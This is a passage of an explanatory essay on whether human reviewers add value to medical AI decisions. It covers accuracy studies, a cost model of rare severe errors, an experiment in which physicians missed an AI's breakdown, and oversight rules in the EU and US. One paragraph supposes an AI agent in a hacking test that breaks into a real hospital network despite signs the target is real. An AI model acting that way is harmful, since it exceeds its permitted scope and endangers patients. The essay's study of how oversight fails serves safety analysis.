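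They are right that a doctor's other contributions may reduce accuracy, while a doorman's do not. But the 12 million wrong diagnoses show only how much harm better diagnosis could prevent. They can't be used to estimate how many of an AI's errors a physician would catch, or how many errors a physician would add. The driving comparison is more relevant because it involves people using automation, but a driver who is steering has a different job from a reviewer who checks finished decisions.

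In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician questions what the studies measured. He points out that choosing the right test or following a guideline is a process, and that hospitals have spent decades learning that better processes do not always produce healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the rate of treatment failure.

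The Kenyan clinicians worked with the AI, so the trial did not test AI alone. Ranji's objection also weakens the evidence against human review. Most experiments in which physicians lowered an AI's score counted correct diagnoses or points on a marking scheme, so they do not show whether patients would have come to more harm.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians have to remain in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also objected that medicine is not a collection of tasks. That may be true, but it does not settle who should do any particular task. A hospital could agree with him and still let AI read routine scans alone.

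Whyte objected more specifically that some of the cited studies are only simulations and others contradict the essay, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Emanuel concedes that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. The medical reference service epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

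Regulators want a physician involved until there is more evidence on how the AI performs alone, but always involving a physician limits that evidence. Hospitals can partly solve this problem by recording the AI's decision before the physician acts, then following up the patients on whom the two differed. No patient has to depend on the AI alone while the hospital collects this evidence.

Several people in the dispute have something to gain. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a primary care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Khosla's later article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, disputes the view that doctors must always have the final say and discloses the investment in Curai. According to a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm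 with healthcare holdings. The AMA represents the doctors whose work is at stake. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but the meta-analysis behind the second step came from researchers who had no part in the essay.

### Rare and costly errors

A reviewer whose interventions are nearly all mistakes can still be worth keeping. Suppose an AI gets ten of 10,000 decisions wrong, which makes it right 99.9% of the time, the figure Emanuel used. Each error does 100 units of harm. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects three of the errors and wrongly changes 100 correct decisions, doing 1 unit of harm each time. The reviewer therefore prevents 300 units of harm and causes 100.

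| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors, costing 100 each | 10 | 7 |
| Minor errors, costing 1 each | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 98.93% |
| Total cost of errors | 1,000 | 800 |

Emanuel's prediction is correct here, since 100 of the reviewer's 103 interventions are mistakes and accuracy falls by about one percentage point. Yet the reviewer saves 200 units. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show negative added value, and an organisation that removed the reviewer on that basis would lose those 200 units.

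The reviewer's time also costs something. Review pays if

(severe errors caught × cost of each) − (correct decisions spoiled × cost of each) > decisions reviewed × cost of reviewing one.

At 0.01 units per decision, review costs 100 units and the organisation gains 100 overall. At 0.05 units, review costs 500 and the organisation loses 300. The break-even price is 0.02. Even at 0.05 units, the organisation could still review selectively. Suppose it can pick out the 2,000 riskiest decisions, and these include the three errors that the reviewer catches and a fifth of the decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review would then save 280 units and cost 100.

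Organisations rarely know these numbers. If one decision in 1,000 is a severe error, a test with 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). The organisation might then conclude that the AI never makes severe errors. Even a record of all 10,000 decisions would be a poor measure of the reviewer. A reviewer with a 30% chance of catching each severe error would catch at most one of the ten about 15% of the time, and review would then seem to save nothing even if it were free.

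In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. With 100 planted errors, an organisation could estimate a 30% catch rate to within about nine percentage points. Collecting 100 natural errors would take about 100,000 decisions. The method works only if planted errors resemble the AI's real ones, and the most damaging errors may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

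Some failures would not lower a capability score. Suppose a company tests how well an AI agent can break into computer systems and tells it that the targets are simulations. A mistake in the setup connects the agent to the internet, and it breaks into a hospital's network despite signs that the network is real. Successful break-ins raise the score on a test of hacking skill, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent will stop when the target turns out to be real.

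An AI could fail in these ways, which is a reason to want some independent check on it, but that does not show that a human reviewer would be a good check.

### A person in the loop as a safeguard

Official bodies often assume that human reviewers are useful. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that this approach depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

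Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how well physicians cope when a reliable AI breaks down. With an AI's help, 48 participants classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. When its accuracy was 0%, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

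Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to give their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise. This second design is a form of cognitive forcing, which is supposed to stop people from relying on the AI.

In the first block the participants scored 81%, nine points below the AI. In the last block, where they could have scored 100% by always contradicting the AI, they scored 58%. From the second block on they did better than the AI but worse than the unassisted first answers. Those first answers did not become less accurate over the experiment, so the decline came from the AI's bad advice, not from tiredness. Afterwards only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

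Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

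Compared with the AI alone, the participants lowered accuracy by about nine points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 points when it failed completely. If an AI were always in one of those two states, human review would raise average accuracy only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time. No hospital would knowingly keep using an AI that failed that often. Much of a reviewer's value during a breakdown comes from noticing and reporting it, and most of these participants did not notice.

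The experiment has limits. Of the participants counted as physicians, 37.5% were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. On a ward, other information might help staff notice the fault, but they might also miss more when tired and hurried.

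In deciding whether to remove human review, the most important factor may be whether the reviewer has information the AI lacks. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many of their algorithm's faulty scores, and they could look up the public records that the algorithm was supposed to use. The participants in the heartbeat study had only the recording. A reviewer with a separate source of information is probably a much better safeguard than one who only rechecks what the AI has already seen.

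Duke Health's *Comment* describes a commentary that names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. Participants in the heartbeat study could replay every recording as often as they liked, and they made the final decision. They lacked only up-to-date knowledge of how well the AI was working, which a clinician seeing one patient at a time can hardly get. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share the task of oversight, since they can monitor thousands of cases for changes that no individual would see.

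### Green's critique and accountability

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green concludes that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the frontline worker. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

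Green and Emanuel both observe that people are poor at correcting algorithms, but they draw different conclusions. Emanuel would remove the reviewer, while Green would ask whether an agency should use the algorithm at all if it was acceptable only because someone was supposed to be checking it. The choice between them depends on how safe the AI is without review, including in its rare worst cases. Evidence that reviewers perform badly doesn't show how safe the AI is without them, because reviewers can be ineffective whether the AI is dangerous or excellent.

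Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. They think departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that someone has to be accountable for doing so.

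Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Many reviewers would not meet this condition. Neely describes an untested review step as just a signature, which leaves the person who signs responsible for the machine's mistakes. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a person make certain decisions, but a poor reason to have them approve decisions they have no real chance to assess.

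An organisation can also be accountable. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the AMA's October 2026 brief on liability would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for a tool's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgements they can meaningfully make.

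### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards that explain the AI's output and structured procedures for overriding it.

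The Act entered into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 mainly concerns whether people can intervene. It does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch or require a comparison of the AI with and without them. A hospital could train its reviewers, give them a working stop button and still not know whether they make its decisions better or worse.

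The United States has no equivalent federal law, and there is some pressure there to reduce human review. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's, although a second opinion would not replace the first doctor. Utah already has an automated programme for renewing prescriptions.

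The most ambitious proposal is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill would license companies to use AI to diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would automatically receive it based on its own sworn statement.

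This standard turns a head-to-head comparison into law. An AI could meet the standard even if a physician working with it would still prevent enough serious harm to be worth the cost. The FDA seems to be considering a similar approach for approving devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper in which, according to Owens, it considers assessing generative AI much as examiners assess physicians.

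The AMA's October 2026 framework requires evidence before an AI agent takes on a clinical function and continued good performance afterwards (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). It would authorise an AI for a defined function instead of licensing it as a provider. The same principle could apply to human review, so that hospitals would have to show that it improves results before anyone counted it as a safeguard.

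Legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed tests that would supply part of that evidence. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants the FDA to have developers test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight. He also wants experts to audit random samples of its decisions once it is in use. The developers' tests would provide the AI-alone results that many medical studies lack.

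The audits would detect frequent errors more reliably than rare ones. If one decision in 1,000 is a severe error, an audit of 100 random decisions has less than a 10% chance of finding one. If a malfunction raises the rate to one in 20, the same audit has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, provided that the auditors can recognise an error. Regular audits could therefore expose the kind of breakdown that most participants in the heartbeat study missed, but finding rare errors would require much larger samples or a reviewer who can catch them case by case.
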